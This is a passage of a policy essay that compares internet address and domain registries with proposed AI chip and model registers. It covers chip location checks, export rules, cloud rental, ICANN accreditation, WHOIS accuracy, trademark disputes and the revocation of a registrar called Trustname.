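In February 2026, AFRINIC barred members from transferring its addresses to other regions. Lu Heng objects in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC* that an address is a number with "no soil, no flag and no passport". He runs LARUS, a leasing firm closely tied to Cloud Innovation, so the policy threatens his business. He is right that nothing about a number ties it to a continent, but a registry can still attach conditions when it gives away a scarce resource.

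A chip has a physical location, and the government there can inspect or seize it, so rules about location make more sense for chips than for internet addresses.

### How a chip register would work

Suppose the AI developer Northfield orders 1,000 chips for a data centre in Singapore.

1. The manufacturer enters each chip's serial number, along with the public half of a secret key built into the chip.
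2. Northfield declares itself the owner and gives the address of the data centre.
3. If Northfield sells 200 of the chips, it and the buyer both report the sale, and the registry changes the record once the two reports match.
4. From time to time, a server at a known place in Singapore sends each chip a random number. The chip signs it with the secret key and sends it back.
5. If a chip fails to answer or answers too slowly, an inspector visits.
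6. When a chip wears out, Northfield shows that it has destroyed the chip, and the registry closes the entry.

The location check uses the same physics as the African measurements, but it is stronger because the chip signs its answer. Any machine can answer for an IP address, whereas only the chip should be able to produce its signature. If the signed answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't pass. The check couldn't distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, but that doesn't matter if the purpose is to keep chips out of China. The check would fail if somebody extracted the key from the chip.

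In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a larger scheme for checking how AI models are trained. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared. The directory would stop anyone from assembling a large cluster that the inspectors didn't know about.

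A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would require signatories to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a declared, monitored site. The institute set the limit very low because it wants to prevent superintelligence. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and many universities and ordinary companies have that many.

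### American bills and export rules

The Chip Security Act is more modest than the treaty. As introduced in May 2025, it would have let the US Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, in effect a register of exported chips. Exporters would have had to report any chip found in the wrong place.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Secretary could require signals that reveal a chip's location, but could also accept inspections or statements from the companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could predict. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound, because a smuggler with a week's notice could borrow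 chips to fill the racks.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for estimating where its chips are, which makes Foster's account more believable.

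In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

Export rules already produce some of the facts a register would need, since a licence application names the buyer and the destination. But the Department of Commerce has no routine way to find out where the chips went next. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If all the money was for servers costing around $300,000 each, with eight leading chips per server, that would be about 67,000 chips.

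US export rules for chips keep changing. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. In June it closed a gap that might have let advanced chips pass through third countries to countries under a US arms embargo.

### Rented chips

A company doesn't need to own or smuggle chips if it can rent them. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in New York's law, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Throughout the 100 days, a chip register would correctly list the cloud company as the chips' owner and its address as their location, but it wouldn't show who was renting them.

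Leased addresses cause the same confusion. ARIN told Beverly and colleagues about a hosting company that used ARIN's addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia. ARIN did not consider this a violation. A cloud company could likewise buy chips from an American supplier, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

Cloud companies can find out more than a chip registry can, because they know who pays and how many chips each customer uses. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal had not become a binding rule by January 2026, when the House of Representatives passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips used over the internet.

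A developer could get around customer checks by splitting its work among ten cloud companies under ten names, so that each saw a customer with 2,900 chips. This would slow the training, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but developers are getting better at training across distant sites. Someone would have to combine the ten companies' records to notice the pattern. The companies would be reluctant to share those records with competitors, but a government office could combine them.

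### Where the comparison holds

| Stage | IPv4 address | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fixed at about 4.3 billion | A few manufacturers, who make more every year |
| Counting | Every address is alike | A new chip may do the work of several old ones |
| Sale | The buyer wants the record changed | A buyer who isn't allowed to have the chip wants no record |
| Temporary use | A lease, usually missing from public records | Cloud rental, which only the cloud company sees |
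| Use in the wrong place | A breach of some registries' rules | Possibly a crime under export law |
| What can leave | Nothing of lasting value | A trained model |

The biggest difference is in the row on sales. Address buyers report their purchases because other networks may reject their routes if the record lists someone else. Chip buyers lack this incentive because a chip works no matter who is recorded as its owner. Scarcity makes honest address buyers more eager to register, but it raises the price smugglers can get for chips.

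Manufacturers could narrow this difference by giving repairs and software updates only to registered owners. Big cloud companies would then have a reason to keep their entries up to date, but smugglers probably wouldn't be swayed, because they already do without official repairs.

One clear advantage of registering chips is that nobody can copy them. Northfield can't put the same chip in both Singapore and Shenzhen, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run it in both. But a model can be moved off the chips that trained it. Mark Datysgeld's example, a 200-gigabyte version of Qwen, would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes, while the chips that trained it would stay in place and pass every location check.

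### Four objections

Critics point first to the chips that people already own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. No register lists those chips, and their owners won't register them voluntarily.

This problem shrinks with time. If the world's computing power doubles every year, chips from before the register will provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. But 140,000 chips, if all were as fast as an H100, could still carry out nearly five of the 10^26-operation training runs at once.

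Chips made in China are harder to register. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. American law cannot put those chips in a register. China could keep its own register, but other countries would want inspectors to verify it, and whether China would accept them is a political question.

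Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,300 in three years. A site with 1,300 chips uses only a few megawatts, as much as a small factory, and is much easier to hide than one with 29,000.

Supporters reply that the most capable models at any given time will still need the biggest clusters, and there are few of these. Pilz and colleagues examined 500 AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had about 75% of their combined computing power and China 15%, and companies owned 80%. The largest, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, a load any electricity supplier would notice. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so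 the exact shares are uncertain.

A register of large sites could therefore start with a few companies that are easy to find. It would cover each new level of ability when it first appeared, and probably for a year or two afterwards. To cover it for longer, the registry would have to keep lowering its threshold and register thousands of smaller owners. The draft treaty instead sets a very low threshold from the start and would also restrict research into more efficient training.

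Finally, a list of chips doesn't show how they are being used. The same 29,000 chips could be training a dangerous new model or answering homework questions. Training and serving customers are also becoming harder to tell apart from outside the building. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to grade, which looks much like answering customers. Shavit's snapshots might reveal the difference, but companies would have to let inspectors examine evidence about their most valuable secrets.

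## Accreditation and the accuracy of records

A registry gets most of its information from forms that other people fill in. Verisign and ICANN both depend on the registrar to collect details from the baker who holds example.com, and ICANN decides through accreditation who may be a registrar.

Accreditation differs from both registration and licensing. Registering a car puts it on a list, and a driving licence permits somebody to drive. In Britain the government also accredits private garages by authorising them to carry out the yearly roadworthiness test. A garage may test cars while it meets certain conditions, and it can lose that authority if it passes unsafe ones. ICANN accredits GoDaddy to register domain names in the same way, but it doesn't license GoDaddy's customers, such as a baker, to run their businesses or publish websites.

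### What a registrar has to do

A company that wants to sell generic names first pays ICANN $3,500, which ICANN keeps even if it rejects the application. According to ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation*, the company should also have ready access to $70,000, though ICANN accepts less from some applicants, such as a subsidiary of a well-funded registrar. Once accredited, the company pays $4,000 a year on top of the fees for each name. Accreditation lasts five years at a time.

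Under ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013), a registrar must:

- collect each customer's contact details and look into any report that they are wrong
- regularly deposit a copy of its customer records with an escrow agent, an outside company that keeps the copy in case the registrar fails
- publish an email address for complaints about abuse, and give the police a phone line that somebody monitors day and night
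- review well-founded police reports within 24 hours
- answer for any resellers that sell names on its behalf
- have a senior executive certify every January that it has kept to the agreement
- accept up to two audits a year, and office visits at ten days' notice

An amendment of April 2024 added a duty to act promptly against phishing, malware and similar abuse, as ICANN (2024) told registrars.

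The agreement also required $500,000 of liability insurance, which ICANN wanted to compensate customers for losses caused by a registrar's wrongful acts. ICANN dropped the rule in 2015. It explained that the usual policies mostly pay for accidents on the premises, so they would cover a visitor who slipped in the registrar's office but not a customer whose name the registrar had failed to renew. The policies were also hard to buy in some countries. Esther Dyson's plan to make owners of .agent names carry insurance could fail in the same way, unless insurers sell a policy that covers what agents do wrong.

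These conditions keep out very few companies. In September 2026 the owner of DropCatch, a service that registers expired domain names, obtained 300 more accreditations for shell companies with names like DropCatch.com 1546 LLC. It now has over 1,500, almost 47% of the world total of 3,323 (Murphy, 2026). At ICANN's listed prices, the 300 applications would have cost about $1 million, and holding all its accreditations costs $6 million a year.

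The entry checks also cover finances and technical ability, which are weak predictors of how a company will behave. In early 2024 ICANN accredited an Estonian firm that later advertised "bulletproof" registration. The firm promised on its website to act against a customer's domain name only after court orders from three countries. ICANN withdrew the accreditation in September 2026.

### When a registrar fails

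Some companies have skipped the entry checks by buying an accredited company and taking over its role, which ICANN's *Registerfly and Registrars* (2007) calls "back-door accreditation". In one case, ICANN accredited a firm called Top Class Names around the end of 2004. The firm changed its name to RegisterFly.com within months and later had new managers.

RegisterFly had at least 100,000 customers, who held about a million names. Its systems began to fail, its owners sued each other, and customers lost names they had tried to renew. ICANN sent two employees to copy the customer records, but RegisterFly refused to let them in.

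No one else had a copy of RegisterFly's records. Registrars had been required to deposit their data since 2000, but ICANN had never arranged for anyone to receive it, as a subscriber to the NANOG mailing list complained at the time. When ICANN terminated RegisterFly's accreditation, the company asked for arbitration, which stopped ICANN from moving the customers elsewhere. A court held RegisterFly in contempt on 9 May 2007 for not handing over its records. Later that month, GoDaddy agreed to take over RegisterFly's domain names, according to a summary from the GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic names.

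Many of the customers had better protection than they knew. RegisterFly had sold most of its names as a reseller for eNom, another accredited registrar, and ICANN held eNom responsible for those names, according to Netcraft's *With RegisterFly in Chaos, ICANN Threatens Action*.

ICANN set up the escrow programme that same year. Registrars now deposit their records daily or weekly. ICANN pays if they use DENIC Services, a German company, and they pay if they prefer another approved agent. By May 2013 the programme covered 99.9% of generic names, according to ICANN's *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2013). When a registrar loses its accreditation today, its customers move as follows:

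1. ICANN asks other registrars to express interest, typically within a week. Meanwhile, the failed registrar may propose a successor. ICANN can refuse, for instance if the successor is a sister company and the move looks like a way to escape debts.
2. If ICANN refuses, or gets no proposal, the qualified registrars that expressed interest have a week to submit bids.
3. ICANN scores the bids. A form published by ICANN (2021) gave 15 points for meeting a deadline within five days and another 15 for renewing .com names at $14 or less.
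4. The winner receives the escrowed records, and the registries change the registrar on every entry.
5. The winner contacts the customers, who pay nothing until their names come up for renewal.

When fewer than 1,000 names need a new registrar, ICANN usually chooses one from a pool it has already vetted, without taking bids. The process is weakest for customers who registered through a privacy service. According to ICANN's *FAQs for Non-Renewal of Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the new registrar typically receives only the service's details and has to rely on the service to pass on its messages.

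This works because all registrars do the same job. Northfield, the imaginary developer of the Heron model, sells Heron through two cloud companies. If one closed, a hospital could move to the other within days, but if Northfield closed, nobody could supply Heron without its weights. An escrow agent could hold a copy, though thieves would be tempted to steal it, and someone would have to decide who was fit to run the model afterwards. Depositing only the records of which versions were running, and where, would be cheap and much safer.

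### Who would do the registrar's job for AI

ICANN introduced competing registrars to bring prices down. In 1999 Network Solutions was the only registrar and charged $50 a year for a name. By March 2007 there were more than 850 registrars, and the wholesale price of most names was $6. An AI register would have no retail price to lower and would deal with only a handful of frontier developers, so it may not need intermediaries. Someone still has to collect and check the facts, and there are four obvious candidates.

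Cloud hosts could reliably report who pays for the chips and how many each customer uses, but they can't easily tell what a customer's model can do. They also have a financial reason not to reject a customer over a faulty form, since the 29,000-chip training run described earlier would bring its host about $140 million. Domain registrars have the same conflict of interest on a much smaller scale, because they earn nothing from a customer they reject. A developer with its own data centres, such as xAI, has no outside host to report on it.

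Independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are the best qualified to judge what a model can do. But they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and if the developer also chooses and pays them, they may lose the next job by writing a harsh report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that rules can fix this problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The FRONTIER bill would license the firms that assess AI developers, and applying these rules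 to them would make the licence more credible.

National regulators don't compete with developers for business, and they can demand documents. Few have enough staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. McKernon and colleagues argue that governments would acquire such staff by running a register themselves, which is plausible if they can match the salaries developers pay. Regulators also have conflicts of interest, since a government that wants its own AI industry to win may not scrutinize its biggest AI company closely.

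Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so they will have to supply most of the information, even though they have the strongest reasons to slant it. They should probably file directly with a regulator, which would accredit evaluators to check what it can't check itself.

Another proposal would accredit whole countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards, check whether each government enforced the standards on its own developers, and certify jurisdictions on that basis. National regulators would oversee individual firms and models. Participating countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them.

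The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' safety oversight and leaves governments to oversee the airlines. The international body for AI would need only a small staff and would seldom have to see a company's secrets. This arrangement would also suit AI better than ICANN's chain of contracts, because developers already answer to national law.

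The plan would be hard to enforce because a few countries matter far more than the rest. If the organisation found American or Chinese oversight inadequate, the other members would have to shut out products built on most of the world's best models, so they might well decide the oversight was adequate after all. Withdrawing a certificate would also punish a country's careful developers along with the careless one. The plan would work best on smaller countries that might otherwise attract developers with lax rules.

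### WHOIS before 2018

WHOIS was the public directory of domain name holders. Anyone could look up a domain name and see the holder's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Police used it to trace fraudsters, and network engineers used it to reach whoever was responsible for a broken server.

In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 3.89 million domain names, 8.65% of those under .com, .net and .org, had contact details that were obviously false or incomplete. It reported 45 bad entries to ICANN to see whether they would be corrected. GAO's *Internet Management* says that a month later 11 registrants had supplied better details, one name was gone, and the other 33 entries had not been corrected.

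Contact details can look valid and still be false, so NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, later tried to reach the registrants of 1,419 domain names. Its staff checked whether mail could reach each address, looked for independent evidence linking the registrant to it, and then telephoned the registrant. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) found that only 23% of records passed all three tests and about 8% failed all three.

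The 23% figure understates how accurate WHOIS was, because someone with an unlisted number or no wish to answer a survey would also fail. The share doubled under a looser test, which mainly required that the registrant could be found and would confirm owning the name. NORC found no stolen identities among the people it reached, and explained that registrants had no need to steal an identity because nobody asked them to prove theirs. It also warned that the cost of checking would raise the price of a name, and that a registrar would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one checking.

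Since the 2013 agreement, registrars have had to verify a new customer's email address or phone number within 15 days and suspend the name if they can't, The Verge reported in *ICANN to require verified email, phone number for domain registration*. This modest check shows that someone can be reached at that address or number. Domain Incite noted that a later accuracy survey would have counted a record as correct even if it gave a stranger's address and a throwaway email account.

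### Redaction and requests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. Publishing millions of home addresses was hard to reconcile with it, so ICANN let registrars hide personal details, and most hid them for customers worldwide. Anyone who wanted to know who held a domain name now had to ask the registrar and give a reason.

In November 2023 ICANN opened a trial of a central service for these requests. Participation was voluntary for registrars, and at the end of two years 80 were taking part, which together managed 46% of generic names. ICANN (2026) reports that people looked up more than 40,400 names and submitted over 3,700 requests, about 150 a month. Registrars approved 26% of the requests and denied 55%. For the remaining 19%, they released part of the data or the data was already public.

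Not every denial means that a registrar was hiding something. ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024) lists the reasons registrars gave for 597 denials in the first few months. They cited the law in 218 cases and an incomplete request in 141. Tucows, a large registrar, complains that many requests came from customers who only wanted help with their own domain names, and that the system made it record these as denials. It left the trial over this and other problems. Through its own system, Tucows (2026) disclosed data in 80% of requests in the first quarter of 2026. That was only 118 requests, and Tucows has an interest in looking helpful, but the gap between 26% and 80% suggests that a well-prepared request has a fair chance of success.

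Registrars still have no good way to judge who should receive registrants' details. In December 2025 an Indian court ordered them to give these details within 72 hours to anyone with a "legitimate interest". GoDaddy appealed, saying that it couldn't tell who had one and might have to leave India, Murphy reports. Accrediting the people who request details could help. If an outside body vetted police forces, security researchers and trademark lawyers in advance, a registrar would only need to check that the person asking was on the list.

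Hiding the records has also made errors harder to find, because people can't report a false address that they can't see. ICANN received 1,091 complaints about inaccurate details in 2025, according to its *2025 Registrar Complaints per Compliance Approach & Process*. That is about one for every 240,000 generic names, but it doesn't show that the rest are correct.

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, now requires registries and registrars to verify registrants' details, publish those of companies and other organisations, and answer justified requests for registration data within 72 hours. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting this into national law. The directive leaves the method of verification largely open. Denmark's registry, which began verifying registrants before the directive, checks Danish registrants against the national population register. A country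 without such a register has to rely on scanned passports or a code sent by email.

### Micfo's invented officers

Address registries have long asked for more proof than domain registrars do. ARIN, the North American registry, asked applicants for company documents and evidence that they needed the addresses. From 2014, Amir Golestan, who ran a hosting company called Micfo in Charleston, South Carolina, supplied both through shell companies with invented officers. He also gave ARIN notarised statements in the names of people who didn't exist. He obtained about 758,000 IPv4 addresses, which prosecutors valued at $9.9 million to $14.4 million.

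ARIN uncovered the scheme in 2018 and in 2019 won an arbitration that let it take addresses back. Golestan pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2021 and received a five-year prison sentence in 2023.

The companies were properly registered, so each application could look sound by itself. ARIN relied on state company registers and notaries, and neither had checked that the officers were real. An AI register would have the same weakness. A developer could divide its work among several companies to stay under a revenue threshold, and New York's ownership disclosure would reveal the link only if the companies named their owners truthfully. Checking filings against one another for shared addresses, staff or chips would catch more of these cases than examining each filing carefully.

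### What to publish about a model

The sensitive information in an AI filing is nearly the opposite of that in WHOIS. Registrars now hide who holds a domain name, and everything else about the domain is public. A frontier model's developer is usually a famous company with no reason to hide its identity. The sensitive facts are what the model can do and how the developer trained and protects it.

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost the whole register confidential. Test results might show criminals which abilities to look for, and a list of data centres and of people with access to the weights would help thieves and saboteurs. Details of training methods could help competitors catch up and make everybody rush. They add that a confidential register would be faster to set up because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers.

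Outsiders could test WHOIS because they could read it, and their findings embarrassed ICANN into acting. If nobody outside the government can read an AI register, nobody will notice that a filing contradicts what the developer told its customers, or that officials have stopped reading the filings. Publication also lets the hospital check whether the tests on file are for the version it uses, which it couldn't learn from a simple confirmation that the model is registered.

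Other industries split the record. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration publishes which drugs it has approved, with basic information about each, and keeps proprietary trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes how to classify and label a substance but not its full composition or how the company makes it. A similar split for AI might look like this:

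| Fact | Who should see it | What the registry could check | What it would take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and contact | Everyone | Company records, and whether anyone replies | Who really controls the company |
| Version and release date | Everyone | The fingerprint, if people can download the weights | Whether an online service still runs that version |
| Training computation | Regulator; the public sees only that it passed the threshold | Chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use | Any use of undeclared chips |
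| Dangerous capabilities | Regulator, with a public summary | An evaluator can repeat the tests | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Security | Regulator only | Inspections and attempted break-ins | What staff do between visits |
| Training data and methods | Regulator, in outline | Interviews and logs at the developer's office | Most of it |

The first two rows are roughly what a domain registry can manage, and a small office could handle them. Information on capabilities and security is the main reason to have a register of frontier models, and for those rows the registry needs evaluators and inspectors. Even they can mostly just confirm problems, not rule them out. Getting a model to design a working cyberattack proves that it can, but if one evaluator fails, a more skilled one might still succeed.

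A fingerprint would make the confidential part a little more trustworthy. When Northfield files its safety tests, the registry could publish a fingerprint of the document without publishing the document itself. If Northfield later had to produce the tests in court, anyone could confirm that it hadn't rewritten them, though not that they were honest when filed.

To confirm that its records are accurate, the registry would have to visit developers. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already accept such visits. Inspectors confirm what the laboratories have disclosed, and the government runs background checks on key staff. ICANN could never do this for 260 million generic domain names, but a registry with a dozen frontier developers could inspect them all every year by visiting one a month.

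## Revocation: removing a name, a company or a model

Suppose a thief breaks into the baker's website and adds a page that imitates a bank's login screen. The registrar could switch off example.com. That would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the bread orders and the baker's email. The hosting company, which owns the machine the website runs on, could delete just the false page. ICANN could withdraw the registrar's accreditation, but another registrar would then take over the name and the page would stay up.

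Revocation can mean removing an entry, removing an intermediary's permission, or stopping an activity. Registrars and registries can remove entries, and ICANN can remove a registrar's permission. Only whoever runs the machines can stop the activity, though losing a domain name usually forces a fraudster to start again.

| What goes | Who can remove it | How long it takes | How the loser can appeal |
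|---|---|---|---|
| A name, for fraud | Its registrar or registry | Minutes to order, up to two days to take full effect | Argue with the registrar, or sue |
| A name, in a trademark dispute | An arbitration panel | About two and a half months | Sue within ten business days |
| A registrar's accreditation | ICANN | Two to three months from the first breach notice | Arbitration, which delays the termination |
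| A block of addresses | A regional internet registry | A year or more if the holder fights | Arbitration or court |
| A web page | The hosting company | Minutes | Whatever the hosting contract allows |

A registrar suspends a name by setting its status to clientHold, and the registry then stops publishing the name's entry. The registrant keeps the registration, so the registrar can restore the name later. A registrant who thinks the suspension is unfair has few options. In 2025 ICANN received 320 complaints about suspended names and sent registrars 42 initial inquiries about them, none of which led to a breach notice.

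ICANN cannot disable a single domain name. It could ask for an entire top-level domain to be removed from the root zone, but it has refused when states requested this for another country's domain.

A regional internet registry can take back addresses from a holder that lied or broke its agreement, though other networks must then act on the change. ARIN took about a year to reclaim addresses from Micfo, and courts blocked AFRINIC when it tried to do the same with Cloud Innovation.

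### Trademark disputes

Suppose a stranger registers northfield-heron.com and copies the login page of Northfield, Heron's developer. Northfield could use the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), an arbitration procedure that ICANN introduced in 1999. Everyone who registers a generic name agrees to it. Northfield would have to show that:

- the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark
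- the stranger has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it
- the stranger registered the name and used it in bad faith

A panel of one or three experts decides a domain name dispute from written arguments, typically about two months after the complaint, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. If the complainant wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the name, unless the current holder has gone to court in the meantime, as CircleID's *How long does a UDRP case take* (2017) explains.

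A panel can only transfer or cancel a name, so Northfield would get no compensation. Transfer is nearly always better. GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* questions why any trademark owner asks for cancellation, since the same squatter can register the cancelled name again.

UDRP panels issued 8,476 decisions in 2025, 0.9% fewer than in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026). But the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that handles more than half of them, had a record 6,282 cases, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). That figure includes cases that later settled and disputes over country-code domains with their own policies. In the second quarter of 2026, UDRP decisions rose by more than 11% from a year earlier, according to GigaLaw.

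*Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) notes that some legal scholars think the rules favour trademark owners. The complainant chooses which of the five approved providers will hear the case, so a provider that often sided with registrants could lose business. A panel can declare that a trademark owner complained in bad faith, but it can't fine the owner. But a high success rate for trademark owners doesn't prove bias, because many cases are plain fraud and many registrants never reply.

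The losing registrant's right to go to court is a safeguard, but the UDRP is too slow to stop a fraud in progress. In one of the 2025 cases that WIPO describes, a fraudster using a false domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to their own bank account. The UDRP would already apply to AI agents registered in the Agent Name Service (ANS) under generic endings, because their names contain domain names. A supplier could use it to win an impostor's name, but the impostor would have two months to collect payments first.

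### The duty to act on abuse

Since April 2024, registrars have had to act promptly when they have usable evidence that a customer's domain name is being used for phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site) or spam that delivers any of these. The duty doesn't cover other website content, such as pirated films or false news.

The registrar may choose any action that is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. If a fraudster registered the name, suspending it is the obvious choice. If the name belongs to the hacked baker, calling the baker or the hosting company may do less damage. From May 2025 to April 2026, ICANN counted 129 resolved cases in which somebody had registered the name for abuse and only 12 in which somebody had hijacked a legitimate one.

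When a registrar ignores a report, the person who sent it can complain to ICANN, which then works through these steps:

1. ICANN checks that the complaint concerns something in the registrar's contract and that the person reported the problem to the registrar first.
2. It sends the registrar an inquiry, usually with about a week to answer. It may send a second and a third.
3. If the registrar has broken the same rule before, ICANN can skip some of these and send an escalated notice.
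4. It publishes a breach notice, which gives the registrar 21 days to put things right.
5. It terminates the accreditation, with about two weeks' notice. It can instead suspend the registrar's right to add new names.

Very few complaints get far. ICANN's figures for 2025 are:

| Stage | Abuse complaints | All complaints about registrars |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,206 | 17,884 |
| Closed before any inquiry | 7,351 | 12,933 |
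| First inquiry | 541 | 2,043 |
| Second inquiry | 79 | 249 |
| Third inquiry | 20 | 65 |
| Escalated notice | 14 | 84 |
| Breach notice | 2 | 10 |
| Termination | 0 | 8 |

Six of the eight terminations were for unpaid fees, two were for breaches that the registrar had not fixed within 21 days, and none was for abuse, according to ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries*. Both registrars terminated for breaches had let their public lookup service for registration data go down.

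These figures make ICANN look more passive than it was. The rows don't all cover the same group of complaints, because an inquiry sent in January 2025 could concern a complaint from December 2024. ICANN also received about 2,300 more abuse complaints than it closed that year, so many were probably still open.

ICANN had little to act on in most of the complaints it closed early. It rejected an average of 435 phishing complaints a month between May 2025 and April 2026. In 40% of them, the complainant hadn't shown that they had reported the phishing to the registrar or registry. In another 32%, the registrar or registry had already disabled the domain name.

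The table also omits problems that a registrar fixed after an inquiry. Separate monthly figures from ICANN show 190 phishing cases resolved with registrars over those twelve months, and in 123 of them the registrar suspended the name. The threat of a breach notice is probably enough to make most registrars act, because they have businesses to protect.

CircleID's *ICANN's New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* warns that complaint totals are a poor measure of abuse. In April 2026 ICANN received 4,420 abuse complaints, four times the usual number. That month it judged 93.8% of all complaints invalid, according to Hedlund's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026), and it planned to speak to people who repeatedly sent large batches of them. An AI regulator that accepts complaints from the public should expect something similar.

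### Trustname

The "bulletproof" Estonian registrar, which wanted court orders from three countries before it would act, was called Trustname. It had fewer than 1,500 generic names. In early 2026 ICANN found that it was closing abuse reports without investigating them, sometimes because the sender used a free email service. Trustname adopted a plan to improve on 16 February, and the following months went like this:

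- **17 April:** ICANN sent a first inquiry about new cases. Over the next month it sent escalated notices about these and others.
- **10 June:** It issued the first breach notice. Trustname had confirmed that one name was spreading malware, then warned the customer that it might suspend the name within three business days and advised being "fully ready for domain migration". Another name impersonated a UDRP provider to collect people's personal details, and Trustname acted only after ICANN intervened.
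- **26 June:** ICANN issued a second breach notice.
- **16 July:** It issued a third, about one phishing site. Trustname had taken nine days to investigate. It then said on 11 July that it had put the name on clientHold, but the site was still up two days later. Trustname said the hold had come off by accident and that it had restored it. The site was still up on 14 July, and Trustname finally applied the hold after ICANN asked again.
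- **26 August:** ICANN issued a fourth breach notice.
- **27 August:** It terminated the accreditation, with effect from 11 September.

The details up to July come from ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* of 10 June 2026 and its notice of 16 July. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* covers the end of the case.

ICANN took 78 days from the first breach notice to termination, and more than six months from the February plan. Meanwhile, the share of Trustname's names that people reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August. Trustname had so few names that the August share was at most about 150 of them, but one convincing copy of a bank's website can cheat a lot of people.

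ICANN gave two grounds for the termination. Trustname hadn't fixed its earlier breaches, and it had committed at least three serious breaches within twelve months. The rule about repeated breaches is useful because without it a registrar could ignore every report, fix only the few cases that ICANN took up, and carry on indefinitely.

Termination didn't remove the names. ICANN said it would move them to other registrars, which would then have to deal with any phishing sites that used them.

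Most terminations are more routine. In April 2026 ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees. Seven of the notices went to contacts with the same surname, so there were probably fewer than eleven businesses. ICANN had sent one of the seven, Netestate, a breach notice on 11 February and given it until 4 March to comply, according to ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026). Netestate lost its accreditation on 17 April, 65 days after the breach notice, compared with 93 days for Trustname.

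Four more registrars lost their accreditation in May, also for not paying. Domain Incite reports that none of them had any generic names and two had never sold one. ICANN had renewed one of the four accreditations the year before, although the company already owed it money.

A missed payment is easy to prove, but ICANN needed months of correspondence to show that Trustname was too slow. An AI registry would have the same difficulty. Officials could take only weeks to strike off a developer that forgot to file a form, but a developer with a dangerous model and good lawyers could argue for much longer about whether its safeguards were adequate.

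### Switching off a hosted model

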